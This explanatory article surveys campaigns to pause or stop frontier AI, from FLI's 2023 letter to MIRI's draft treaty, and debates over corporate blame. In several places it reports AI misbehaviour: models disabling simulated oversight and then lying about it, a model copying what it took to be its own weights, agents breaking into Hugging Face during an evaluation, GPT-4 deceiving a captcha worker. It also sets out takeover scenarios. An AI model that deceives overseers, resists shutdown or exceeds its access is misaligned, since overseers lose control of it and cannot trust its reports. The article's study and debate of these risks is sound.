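# Campaigns to pause or stop frontier AI, and their case against the companies that build it

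## The demand to stop and the grounds for blame

Campaigns to pause or stop frontier AI try to make companies stop training the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. These companies, known as frontier developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since March 2023 campaigners have written open letters, marched, blockaded offices, gone on strike and backed bills. They predict that AI may escape human control, possibly killing everyone, and they accuse the companies of knowing this and continuing anyway. Someone can accept the prediction but reject the accusation, for example because they think a careful company does more good by competing to build frontier AI than by staying out.

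In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit, published the open letter asking for a six-month halt that inspired PauseAI's name. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht that May, after putting his job on hold because he was worried about AI. According to PauseAI's *About Us* page, its first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Volunteers now run chapters in countries including Canada, Nigeria and Australia, and FLI has become the group's largest single funder, as the journalist Goldman reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). PauseAI US, a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist by training, lobbies for an international treaty to pause frontier development. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter launched Stop AI in 2024 after splitting from PauseAI over civil disobedience. They favoured it, but PauseAI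 rules it out where it means breaking the law.

### How a model comes to misbehave

A frontier model is a very large network of simple processing units, joined by connections of varying strength, called weights. Engineers train the network on examples rather than writing out its behaviour as instructions. Whenever its output is wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of development. In pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers reward outputs they like and penalise those they dislike, using human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, automatic checks. They may then connect the model to tools such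 as a web browser and a memory, which makes it an agent, a system that works towards a goal over many steps with little supervision.

Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Few companies can afford this, which is one reason campaigners can name the companies they want to stop. According to the same survey, however, developers can now spread training over several data centres, and can cheaply train a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, so the number of such companies may grow.

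Because behaviour emerges from the weights, developers cannot fully predict or control it. Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developers did not intend, and it can arise even when everyone involved means well. "Aim" here means a pattern in what a system does and does not imply consciousness. Sometimes the reward poorly represents what the developers want. In one experiment described in the survey, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often. In other cases, the training examples are consistent with more than one aim. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and used its navigation skills to reach the old spot, an aim nobody had given it.

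Loss of control means a situation in which people can no longer correct or shut down AI systems that act against their interests. The survey lists three conditions that would all have to be met for this to happen. The systems would need the ability to undermine oversight and a tendency to use it, and people would have to deploy them with enough access to do damage, such as permission to run code on large computing networks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term more widely to include a gradual, passive surrender of decisions to machines, and adds that people might deliberately release highly autonomous systems. Most of the campaigns mean active loss of control, in which a system works against the people trying to control it.

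The argument that this could end in human extinction starts from the premise that a system can reach almost any goal more easily if nobody switches it off or alters it. A capable system with a misaligned goal would therefore tend to conceal what it was doing and resist shutdown. People could usually still shut down such a system today, but they might fail against superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A single failure could be permanent, and people would then survive only if the system's goal happened to allow it. The argument does not assume that the system has malice or feelings.

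Laboratory work supports parts of this. When researchers instructed models to reach a goal "at all costs", the models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about having done so. In another test, a model copied to a new server what it had been led to treat as its own weights. But the survey, which drew on evidence from before December 2025, concluded that the systems of that time could not operate independently for as long as loss of control would require, though the length of the tasks they could complete was doubling about every seven months. Some experts doubt that the necessary abilities will ever arrive, or expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour first. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) rated the scenarios only weakly plausible and recommended continued monitoring.

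Campaigners tend to give higher and more precise estimates of the danger. PauseAI (2026) quoted Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, as saying that most experts put the chance of extinction between 10 and 50 per cent if companies succeed in building superintelligence. A profile of the American group on a volunteering site, Idealist's *PauseAI US*, cites a figure of one in six from surveys of AI researchers. These figures are opinions about machines that do not yet exist, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that expert opinion "varies greatly". The doubters face a similar limit, because tests on existing systems cannot settle how much more capable ones would behave, and the survey finds too little evidence to tell whether present tendencies would grow with capability. A risk of this kind can justify precautions even if no one can reliably quantify it.

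### Three ways of stopping

A pause halts the training of more powerful models, either for a fixed time or until stated conditions hold, while existing models stay in use. The letter of March 2023 asked for at least six months, as the philosophy site Daily Nous reported in *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023). PauseAI wants the halt to last until developers can prove the technology safe and it is under democratic control. When a fixed term ends, training resumes by default, and anyone who objects must make the case again. PauseAI's terms put the burden of proof on developers, and because researchers still regard alignment as an unsolved scientific problem, nobody can say how long such a pause would last.

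A prohibition is a legal ban on building a kind of AI, and lawmakers may agree to lift it once stated conditions are met. Only governments can impose one, whereas companies can pause voluntarily. The two demands overlap, because the 2023 letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not act quickly, and the treaty that PauseAI US seeks would make a pause legally binding.

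A conditional pause is a company's promise to stop if the other leading developers stop too. It is the mildest of the three demands, because the company gives up nothing until its rivals agree. Campaigners designed it to answer the competitor argument, the claim that one company's stopping would achieve nothing, or do harm, because less careful rivals would continue. A chief executive who relies on that argument has, on the face of it, little reason to refuse to make the promise.

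### Misaligned machines or corporate decisions

Some people who want to hold AI companies to account object to this way of talking. When FLI's letter appeared, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) published *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, in which the researchers behind that well-known critique of language models replied that the harms of AI are already present and "follow from the acts of people and corporations". The objection returned with more force in July 2026, after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Fortune (2026) remarked that if the public believes agents act autonomously, human responsibility "dissipates". The legal scholar Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, blamed self-serving hype for steering regulators towards the wrong fixes.

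Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) give the fullest version of this argument in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. They argue that a model's outputs result from human decisions, because managers set the goals and limits within which agents run. They want investigators to look for "AI model hazards", meaning ordinary failures of technical and operational safeguards, for which a company can be held responsible in the usual way. They warn that an investigator who begins by asking why the model behaved as it did risks giving the company a defence.

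The campaigns use the same vocabulary to accuse developers. They argue that if developers know their methods can produce systems with aims nobody chose, and know they cannot reliably detect or correct this, then misalignment is a known defect and the offence is deciding to build a stronger system. On this view, developers are to blame even when a system acts on its own, just as a manufacturer is to blame when an unstable explosive goes off by itself.

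Both camps blame people, but beneath their dispute over wording is a factual disagreement about whether AI systems can be controlled. Nguyen and colleagues see no evidence that the agents in the July incident could not be controlled. If that is right, the remedy is better safeguards, with penalties for companies that neglect them. The campaigners believe that no available safeguard will hold for much more capable systems, and therefore that the companies should stop. Evidence about how far developers can control their systems thus matters much more to the choice of remedy than whether the right word is "rogue" or "negligent".

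### Four meanings of "responsible"

Both camps call the companies responsible, but the word has several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* entry distinguishes between causing an outcome, being properly accountable for it, and having an obligation. The word can also mean legal liability.

A driver whose brakes fail without warning causes the crash that follows, yet few people would blame the driver. Culpability, or deserving blame, usually requires that the person knew of the danger, had control over what happened and lacks an adequate excuse. Philosophers disagree about how much the person must have known. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* explains that blame might require awareness that the act is wrong all things considered, belief in the features that make it wrong, or only the capacity to notice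 those features. The choice of standard matters for a chief executive who sincerely believes that training a stronger model is dangerous but also that, given the competition, it is the best option available. That executive is not to blame under the strictest standard, but under the looser ones knowing about the danger may be enough, unless the competition is a real excuse.

Legal liability has its own tests, which can be easier or harder to meet than the moral ones, as negligence shows. Greenberg's *What does it say about me* uses the standard example of a doctor who prescribes a drug to an allergic patient without checking for allergies. The doctor may be liable even though he never thought of the danger. Civil courts accept negligence as a basis for liability fairly widely, while criminal courts do so less often, and frequently only when it is gross. But a negligence claim normally requires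 someone who has suffered harm. Hugging Face can point to a break-in, but nobody can sue over an extinction that has not happened. The campaigns' gravest accusation, that the companies are gambling with everyone's lives, therefore fits awkwardly into negligence law, because it is about imposing a risk.

A duty to prevent harm concerns the future, and it can fall on people who did not cause the danger. A coastguard must help a sinking boat no matter who damaged it. Similarly, a legislature that has never trained an AI model may still be obliged to regulate those who do. If governments have failed in that duty, the companies may still be to blame, but their culpability would not be enough to establish that a ban is the right law.

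Each campaign raises four questions. Who does it blame: a company, its chief executive, its staff, the government or the whole industry? What does it say they knew, and on what evidence? What could they have done instead, given what their rivals were doing? Who does it ask to act? This is often not who it blames, since a campaign may blame a company but petition a parliament.

### What the chief executives signed

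The campaigns' favourite evidence that the companies knew of the danger is a one-sentence statement released on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers, executives and others signed it, Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The signatories listed with the *Statement on AI Risk* include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the chief executives of the three companies that the campaigns would most often accuse. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent scientists in the field, also signed. There is no serious doubt that the executives signed, because the organisers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according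 to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

Campaigners have cited it ever since. When more than 300 people marched past the London offices of AI companies in February 2026, PauseAI reminded the press that all three men had signed a warning of severe risk to humanity.

After signing the sentence in May 2023, none of the three could plausibly claim that the possibility of extinction had never occurred to him. But the sentence gives no probability and does not mention misalignment, so a signatory might have been thinking of terrorists using AI to design a pathogen. Unlike the FLI letter two months earlier, it contains no demand to stop. It also does not indicate whether the signatories thought their own work made the danger greater or smaller. It shows awareness of a grave risk, which is enough for the looser standards of culpable knowledge but not for the strictest.

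Another view is that it shows hardly any awareness at all. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI executives with the tobacco companies, which fought regulation by casting doubt on the evidence of harm. He argues that AI executives instead advertise enormous future dangers, and so draw lawmakers' attention away from documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. He notes that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, echoed the statement in September 2023 and moments later praised the industry's voluntary rules. That sequence fits his theory, but he infers the motive from the effect and cites no document or witness to support this. The theory also does not easily explain why Hinton and Bengio signed, since they are academics with no frontier company to protect. If he is nevertheless right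 about the executives, their signatures prove little about what they believed, and they would be guilty of misleading legislators about a danger they did not take seriously, rather than of knowingly running that risk.

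## The 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause

FLI dated its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, which most observers then thought was the most powerful AI model. The institute called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable, and include "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange one quickly, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

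FLI wanted the laboratories to use the time to write shared safety protocols with independent experts, and to have outside experts audit them. Any system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would have to meet this standard, which prosecutors must meet in criminal trials. FLI also asked for regulators dedicated to AI, oversight of large concentrations of computing power, liability for harm from AI, and public money for safety research. To show that a halt was possible, it listed technologies that societies had already held back, including human cloning and gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them.

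The letter asked for less than much of the commentary suggested. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause*, published on 31 March 2023, FLI said that it did not want to stop AI research in general or withdraw products already on sale, and that very few developers could train systems large enough to be affected. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher whose work FLI had cited, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. FLI answered that researchers treat the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply above some threshold, but it did not propose a figure.

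The choice of six months is harder to defend. FLI admitted that its reforms would take longer. Its central principle, printed in bold, was that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be good and the risks manageable. That principle set no time limit. A laboratory that resumed training in the seventh month, before the protocols were finished, would have done what FLI asked but broken the principle. In September, Max Tegmark, FLI's president and a physicist at MIT, told The Guardian (2023) that the halt should last until models could meet agreed safety standards. In 2025 FLI dropped the fixed term and called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

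### The accusation and its evidence

FLI named only one developer, OpenAI, and did so to agree with it. But it described laboratories in general as "locked in an out-of-control race" to build systems that "no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control". This amounts to an accusation of recklessness, since it describes companies knowingly building dangerous systems they cannot control. FLI also wrote that society must not leave decisions such as whether to automate away all jobs or risk losing control of civilisation to "unelected tech leaders". This objection is about authority and would apply even if the systems were perfectly obedient, because nobody voted for the executives who would be deciding the future of everyone's work.

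But the words "locked in" also give the developers an excuse, because they imply that no developer can simply leave the race, and if the race is out of control, nobody is directing it. FLI described the laboratories as both reckless and trapped in the same sentence, and it never said which mattered more.

Much of the evidence cited by the Future of Life Institute (FLI) came from the companies themselves. FLI wrote that "top AI labs" had acknowledged the risks, and footnotes in the letter's printable version cite interviews in which Altman told ABC News that he was "a little bit scared" of AI and Hassabis urged caution in *Time*. To show that AI was becoming competitive with humans at general tasks, FLI cited OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and a study by researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. The FAQ added a case that OpenAI had documented, in which GPT-4 tricked a worker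 hired online into solving a captcha, a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs.

FLI's sharpest argument drew on OpenAI's own statement that a time might come to seek independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced developers to agree on limits to the growth of computing power. FLI replied, "We agree. That point is now." OpenAI had set no date, so FLI could not accuse it of breaking a promise, but it could fairly ask what OpenAI was waiting for.

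These sources show that Altman and Hassabis were talking publicly about serious dangers before FLI asked for a pause, and two months before they signed the sentence about extinction. Neither the sources nor that sentence shows how large either man thought the danger was. The sources have another weakness, which critics noticed at once. When a company reports that its own product has remarkable abilities, it is advertising the product as well as admitting a danger.

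### Who signed, and why

More than 1,800 people had signed by 31 March, according to Reuters. FLI's count reached 27,565 on 5 May and stood at 31,810 in August 2026. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had advised FLI's staff on the text, both signed. Other signatories included Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the economist Daron Acemoglu and Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of the AI company Stability AI. Three research scientists at DeepMind signed, including a co-founder of FLI, but Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not.

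Pranksters added fake early signatures, including those of Chinese president Xi Jinping and Meta's then chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. FLI blamed a leak that had put the letter on social media before it was ready, and began verifying signatures.

Elon Musk's signature did more damage. He had co-founded OpenAI and left it on bad terms in 2018, and his foundation gave FLI about €3.5 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor. Within six months of the letter, he had set up his own AI company, X.AI. One critic, in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, objected that a threshold fixed at GPT-4 would hold back OpenAI while its rivals, including the employers of some signatories, caught up. Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had played no part in drafting the letter and that the campaign was "not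 about one company". That may well be true, and a signatory's commercial interest does not make the warning false. But whatever FLI intended, the threshold would have had the effect the critic described.

The signatories were much less united than the list suggests. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) draws on 37 replies, including 21 interviews, from 143 early signatories, mostly from the top of the list, whom two MIT students contacted. Almost none of the respondents had signed in the hope of an actual six-month pause, and a large majority did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Respondents signed because they thought the pace of development was wrong and wanted developers, regulators or the public to take notice. The sample is small and self-selected, so the findings cannot be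 generalised to all 30,000 signatories, but they do show that signing was poor evidence that someone feared extinction or even believed in the pause.

Many of those interviewed did not blame the developers much either. Phillip Isola, a computer-vision researcher at MIT, attributed the rush to competition, by which he meant market forces, money and "incentives toward power". Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan said the companies were "not actively interested in destroying the world", but could not trust one another to stop. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, hoped the letter would give cover to companies that wanted to be cautious. Alessandro Perilli, who runs a research firm, instead attributed the race to personal ambition, which is a much weaker excuse than competition. He thought the people leading these companies saw a once-in-a-lifetime chance to be the one who delivers artificial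 general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at almost any task, and would not let a group of ethicists get in their way.

### The Stochastic Parrots authors reply

The first work FLI cited for its claim of "profound risks" was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper about the biases and environmental costs of large language models. Its listed authors, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, replied through DAIR on 31 March 2023 that FLI had misread the problem.

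They agreed with some of FLI's proposals, such as watermarks to help people recognise synthetic media, but wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. The dangers they listed, as PC Gamer quoted them, were the exploitation of workers and "massive data theft", a flood of synthetic media that reproduces existing oppression, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They objected to FLI's talk of "powerful digital minds" because they thought it persuades people that someone is behind the text. *I also urge you to read this just-published message* (2023), a post that reproduced part of their statement, includes their conclusion that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders."

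FLI's wording gives them some support. The letter asked, "Should we let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth?" without mentioning the people who would write the propaganda or the companies that would sell them the tools. It also wrote of nonhuman minds that might "replace us" and disruptions "that AI will cause". Yet the same letter demanded liability and audits and refused to leave the decisions to company leaders, which makes no sense if the machines are to blame. FLI's FAQ attributed discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power to the use of AI systems, and insisted that FLI cared about these harms too. But neither the letter nor the FAQ mentions how the companies treat the people whose work goes into the models, such as workers who label data for low pay and writers whose work the companies took without permission.

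The four made a stronger argument about the race, which they wrote was "not a preordained path" but "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive". This contradicts FLI's description of the laboratories as "locked in" a race. The contrast is worse for FLI in its FAQ, where it said it believed the laboratories would themselves like a pause but felt competitive pressure to continue. On this point the four, who were the letter's best-known critics, accused the companies more plainly than its drafters did, although they did not ask the companies to stop.

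In 2023 they treated "human-competitive intelligence" as hype, and that scepticism has held up poorly. By July 2026, as Tegmark pointed out in Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, AI had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and was proving new theorems. But their argument about accountability does not depend on that scepticism.

### Altman's answer and other objections

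Altman responded on 13 April 2023, speaking by video at an MIT event. Business Insider reported that he agreed with parts of the letter but thought it "lacked technical nuance about where we need the pause". He said OpenAI had spent more than six months studying GPT-4's safety between its training and release. He also complained that an earlier version of the letter said OpenAI was already training GPT-5, its next model. SiliconANGLE (2023) quoted him as saying, "We are not and won't for some time". The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* reported the same message in June.

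Altman's point about the six months of testing doesn't answer the letter, because OpenAI had delayed a release and FLI wanted to delay training. FLI feared that a laboratory would build something it could not control, and tests on a finished model come too late to prevent that. If OpenAI had no plans to train a stronger model for some time, as Altman's remark about GPT-5 suggested, it could have promised a six-month pause with little immediate sacrifice, though the promise would have kept it from training one if a rival had caught up. OpenAI may even have complied with the letter's wording for a while by accident. Altman used the remark to make FLI look ill-informed, but it also makes it harder to argue that competition prevented OpenAI from pausing.

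Hassabis gave a different objection in a later interview. He argued that a pause by the signatories alone would be useless, because the whole world would have to stop, including China, and nobody could monitor that. He also argued that a long moratorium might make things worse. Chips and data centres would keep improving, and by the end a lone programmer might have enough computing power to build what only a large company could build before. The argument about computing power is stronger against a ten-year halt, his example, than against a six-month one. The monitoring objection applies to both, and FLI had demanded a "verifiable" pause without explaining how to verify it.

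Others thought the danger itself was overblown. In August 2023 Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that the real threats were wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography, and that talk of extinction obscured them. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist whom FLI had cited, stood between the two camps. Her research found that AI already in use could worsen risks such as nuclear war and climate change, and she told Reuters that it did not need human-level intelligence to do so. T-invariant's *Fear of the Stochastic Parrot* was more dismissive. It argued that fakes and changes in the job market were not grave enough to "drop everything" for, and that nobody had a realistic scenario in which language models enslave humanity. The complaint about scenarios was fair, since the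 letter cites books and papers on how control might fail but does not explain it. The complaint is less persuasive now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face, in July 2026, although that incident was far from the enslavement of humanity.

Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian who studies existential risk, traced the AI race to longtermism, the view that shaping the very long-term future is among our most important moral tasks, which critics attribute to FLI. In Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, Torres argued that longtermists had promoted AGI as humanity's saviour, that billionaires believed them and companies began to build it, and that the same people were now alarmed at the speed. Musk's history with both OpenAI and FLI fits this story quite well. But if FLI's circle helped to start the race, it shares the blame with the companies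 rather than clearing them, and its role has no bearing on whether the danger is real.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of extinction from AI for two decades, replied in *Time* that a pause was not enough.

### Why no company paused

No company announced a pause, and no government imposed a moratorium. Six months after the letter, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) described work on advanced AI as "still charging ahead".

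Tegmark nevertheless called the letter a success. He told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause, and that his main aim had been to let people voice their fears without being mocked as Luddites. He pointed to hearings in the US Senate and to the AI safety summit that Britain was about to hold. Axios also credited the letter with making it more normal to express deep fears about AI. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the letter, because ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in November 2022, was forcing politicians to think about AI anyway.

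He blamed the companies' behaviour on competition. He told The Guardian that many corporate leaders had privately wanted a pause, but that "they were trapped in this race to the bottom against each other", and that "no company can pause alone". In an interview reposted as AIPressRoom's *Six months on from the “pause” letter*, he said that a company that tried would lose to its competitors, and someone who did not want to pause would replace its chief executive. In his view, only governments could force everyone to stop together. He thought Musk also wanted a pause but felt that he had to "stay in the game" as long as there was none.

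FLI had asked all the key developers to stop together, in public, and argued in its FAQ that a joint commitment would relieve the pressure that Tegmark later blamed. That pressure explains why no company stopped alone, but the executives need another excuse for not accepting the joint offer, or at least not promising a conditional pause.

Whether competition excuses the companies depends on what they wanted. If each company would prefer that everyone stop, even over continuing alone and winning, then it continues only because it doesn't trust the others to stop, and its silence is hard to excuse. If each company instead wants its rivals to stop so that it can pull ahead, an agreement would collapse unless someone enforced it, and Tegmark is right that governments would have to step in. But in that case the companies wanted to win rather than to pause in the sense he meant, which is what the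 Stochastic Parrots statement had said about the profit motive. Competition is a good excuse only for a company that would give up its lead if it could be sure the others would stop too, and in 2023 no developer had a reliable way to be sure.

Tegmark's evidence about what the executives wanted is weak. It comes from private conversations that nobody else can check, and the executives had good reason to seem worried when talking to the president of FLI. Asked how he knew that they wanted a good future, he said he had known them for years and "can sense it". Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, was more critical. He told Analytics India Magazine that less ethical competitors would overtake any company that paused, but also that many of the companies put profit before safety. If both claims are true, the race explains only part of the companies' conduct.

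The race also does not explain why a company entered it. Musk signed a letter against the race and then joined it, when he did not yet have an AI company for competitors to ruin. He might reply that a careful late entrant could improve the outcome, but that is a different defence from being trapped, and it needs evidence that he was more careful.

Tegmark gave another reason to hold the companies responsible. He told Albergotti that a small number of corporate lobbyists stood in the way of safety standards and used an exaggerated fear of China to derail regulation. A company that wants to escape competitive pressure should welcome a rule that also binds its rivals. If it pays lobbyists to defeat such a rule, it helps to keep that pressure in place. The charge is serious, but Tegmark named no company, and FLI had noted in its FAQ that the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind were calling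 for regulation. Proving the charge would require comparing each company's public appeals with its lobbying on particular bills.

By July 2026 Tegmark was talking less about trapped executives and more about the government that let them carry on. He told Democracy Now! that a New York health inspector can close a sandwich shop that has rats in the kitchen, but nobody could stop the same owner from releasing superintelligent robots that he did not know how to control. He again called the threat from China a red herring spread by lobbyists, arguing that the Chinese government would never tolerate a company whose machines might overthrow it. On this account, legislators share the blame with the companies because they have not written the rules that the companies resist.

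## The call to shut down frontier training everywhere

Yudkowsky published his answer to FLI's letter in TIME on 29 March 2023. He thought a six-month moratorium would be better than none, but he had not signed because he thought FLI was "asking for too little". He wanted governments to agree to stop all large training runs worldwide and indefinitely, with no exception for their own armed forces. He also wanted them to shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips that developers use for training, and to cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI, lowering the cap as training methods improve. If a country outside the agreement built such a cluster, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

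He asked for so much because he confidently expected everyone on Earth to die if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like current conditions. He guessed that learning to build one safely could take 30 years or more.

Yudkowsky once wanted to build superintelligence himself. He founded an institute for that purpose in 2000, then grew worried about the dangers and changed its mission, as Collier recounts in *More Was Possible*, a critical review of Yudkowsky's later book. The institute is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the argument at full length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a New York Times bestseller.

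### From training to extinction

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that when companies train AI systems to succeed at tasks, they also train them to want things. They use "want" as one might say a chess program wants to win, because it defends its pieces and lays traps whether or not it feels anything. Developers can reward success, but they cannot write a chosen aim into the weights or inspect the weights to see which aim has formed. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) summarises their main analogy. Evolution favoured people who survived and had children, yet people crave ice cream and Doritos. Training that selects helpful and honest answers could likewise produce a system whose aims fit with helpfulness during training but conflict with it once the system is more capable.

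The authors then argue that keeping people alive would be the best way to achieve very few of these aims. A superintelligence would have no more reason to look after people than a builder has to use a prime number of stones in a house. If people resisted, they would lose, as a cavalry regiment from 1825 would lose to a modern army. Computer chips switch far faster than neurons fire, a program can copy itself in minutes, and a superintelligence could build weapons using science that nobody yet knows.

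In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect no second attempt at building a safe superintelligence, so engineers could not learn from failure as they normally do. A developer can safely test only systems too weak to kill everyone, and they doubt that methods that work on those systems will work on the first one strong enough to do so. They compare this to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed its tests on Earth. They conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", everyone will die.

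There is some experimental support for the claim about wanting. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* describes a shift towards the book's view, prompted by a report that models judging the same material gave favourable judgements about 74 per cent of the time, but only 3 per cent when told to expect "punishment" for them. This suggests that the models were acting on expected consequences, though they may just have been doing what the instructions implied they should. It doesn't show that their aims would be hostile or strange.

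The claim that nobody has a working method has better support. In 2023 Yudkowsky complained that OpenAI planned to have a future AI "do our AI alignment homework" and that DeepMind had no plan at all. In September 2026 Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted a researcher who thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that month, wrote that without more robust alignment he expected people to "permanently lose control" of a superintelligence, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). He added that most people "could die", which is a weaker claim than that everyone will.

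### Why good intentions are no excuse

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, a careful developer would get the same result as a careless one, whatever its motives or the size of its safety staff. It would then make no difference who won the race, whereas the competitor argument depends on a responsible company building a safer superintelligence than a reckless one would. Having a safety staff would excuse a company for building superintelligence only if the staff had a method that worked.

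But the same reasoning weakens the case against any one company. On this view, if OpenAI shut down, Google would destroy the world anyway, so OpenAI could not save anyone by stopping alone. In his article, Yudkowsky described researchers who foresee a catastrophe, believe others would continue if they quit, and conclude that "they might as well keep going". He called this stupid and undignified, but also a collective action problem that the rest of humanity should help the industry solve. He therefore addressed his demands to governments, though he also blamed the developers.

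*Making Sense of the Death Race*, published on the book's website, tries to explain why people who know the danger carry on. Dario Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophe "on the scale of human civilization" at between 10 and 25 per cent. The article replies that structural engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious failure over fifty years. It says any sane engineer would regard a bridge with Amodei's odds of killing even one person as "closer to a homicide than to normal engineering practice". Engineers calculate their figures from measurements, whereas Amodei's is a guess and might be much too high. But the guess is his own, so it is fair to ask how he can believe it and continue.

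The authors think founders are over-optimistic, as people starting a first big project usually are, and that the field has grown used to trading estimates of doom in casual conversation. A researcher may reason that turning down a huge salary would change nothing. The authors also suspect that many executives don't really believe their own warnings, because someone who expected to kill everyone would show grief or horror. They regard competition with China as a reason people found later, since nobody gave it when OpenAI began. They call all this "normal human behavior" and deny that the people in charge are especially reckless.

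Some of their sympathisers want a harsher judgement. *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working in the AGI industry* asks why people worried about extinction lack the courage to "vilify" the industry's leaders, developers and investors. Yudkowsky and Soares reserve such language for people who would risk every life on Earth for a small chance of personal immortality.

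If executives do not believe their own warnings, they may be negligent, but they are not knowingly gambling with everyone's lives. The authors admit that they are guessing, and one of their own examples suggests the opposite. Musk seems to have considered the danger and accepted it. He said in June 2025 that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that even if it wasn't, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen".

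Yudkowsky may also have helped start the race he condemns. A reviewer in Transformer's *Book Review* wrote that his warnings about the power of AI were "intoxicating" as well as alarming, and mentioned the young Greg Brockman, who later co-founded OpenAI.

### How a shutdown would work

In November 2025 MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues presented a shorter version under the same title at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries would join. The treaty is a prohibition rather than a fixed-term pause. Governments might lift it once researchers had spent several years successfully solving alignment problems and agreed on methods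 that work for superintelligence. The team thinks this could take decades.

They would have preferred to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training it, so they settled on limiting computation, which is easier to measure. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic. They measure hardware against the H100, a common Nvidia chip for AI.

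| What the draft limits | Threshold | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training of any kind | Above 10²² FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it |
| Further training of existing models | Above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training of any kind | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, unless the coalition grants an exception |
| Clusters of AI chips | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

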